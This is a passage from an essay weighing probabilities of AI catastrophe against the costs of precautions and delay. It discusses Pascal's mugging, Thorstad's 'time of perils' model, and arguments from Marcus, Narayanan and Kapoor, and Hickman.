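Marcus had answered the general argument a year earlier. He thinks people who make it confuse what we can know with what might happen, and says that "imprecision is not an excuse for inaction". Nobody can give a precise probability for a disaster caused by synthetic biology either, but people still take precautions against one. Marcus is right that ignorance doesn't make anyone safer. But a government can't decide how much to spend from that alone, and Marcus himself rejects the most extreme precautions because he doesn't think the probabilities are high enough.

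Englander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident in their claim that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or likely to make the risk worse. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That principle is reasonable for a ban, but less convincing when a company wants the freedom to expose everyone else to a danger.

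In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus argues that rough probabilities help people explain what they expect and notice when they should change their minds. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1% chance.

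These figures are inconsistent, which supports Hickman's argument better than the example itself does. A 1% chance of raising the estimate to one in a thousand means the present estimate should be at least one in 100,000, ten times what the person said. Words such as "negligible" would have hidden the mistake. Consistent figures can still be wrong, so this is a better reply to the objection that probabilities are useless than to the objection that they are unreliable.

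### When does a lower bound escape Pascal's mugging?

In the usual example of Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a woman's wallet and promises her an enormous reward. However little she trusts him, he can keep increasing the reward until its expected value exceeds the wallet's. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar danger in arguments about extinction. If the loss includes every person who might ever live, almost any probability could make AI the world's top priority.

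One test is to leave out those future people. At 1% or 5%, the programme in the worked example is still an excellent use of money, so the argument for it does not depend on an astronomical stake. At 0.0001%, it falls short by a factor of 125, and only the value of future generations could justify it. With these costs, the objection stops applying somewhere above 0.01%. A cheaper or more effective precaution would lower that threshold.

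The woman needs a reason to believe the stranger's probability even if it is high, because he could simply claim a 5% chance of keeping his promise. Likewise, a 5% lower bound on the risk of AI catastrophe avoids the objection only if it rests on evidence about the safeguards, rather than on reluctance to write a smaller number.

Future generations may also add less than the objection assumes. In Thorstad's simple model, removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century, because later centuries are just as dangerous. The value becomes enormous only if humanity is in a "time of perils", with a high risk now and a very low one later. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20%. Thorstad thinks humanity is probably not in a time of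 perils.

A related worry is that each person's contribution has only a tiny chance of making a difference. Suppose a $1,000 donation lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a trillion. With eight billion lives at stake, the donation prevents 0.008 expected deaths, or one per $125,000. That would pass the test in the worked example, although the donor might do more good by giving to people in extreme poverty. The tiny probability is not a problem here because the donation is a small share of a programme that makes sense as a whole.

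### The cost of delay

Slowing AI down has drawbacks that a safety budget doesn't include. If AI would make people much richer or cure diseases, slowing it down would delay those benefits, and some people would die before receiving them.

The harm from delay can also be measured in the lives of people alive today. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about six million more deaths, or 0.075% of humanity. To prevent as many expected deaths as it causes, the delay would have to lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by at least 0.075 percentage points.

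Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% should therefore reject the delay even if it would make AI perfectly safe. At 1%, the extra year would have to remove 7.5% of the risk to be worthwhile, and at 5% it would have to remove 1.5%. These requirements are modest if researchers would use the year to solve problems with alignment and monitoring, but much harder to meet if less careful developers would continue development.

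In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. They would rather reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient to its misuse. According to the blogger Stephen Downes, who disagrees with their argument, their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) objects that extraordinary measures respond to harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restrict people who are not directly responsible, and bypass normal government processes.

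Some of these drawbacks are hard to quantify, but the calculation has to include a restriction's effect on the risk itself. If a restriction would make catastrophe more likely, for instance by moving development to a less careful country, a larger lower bound on the risk would not be a reason to adopt it.
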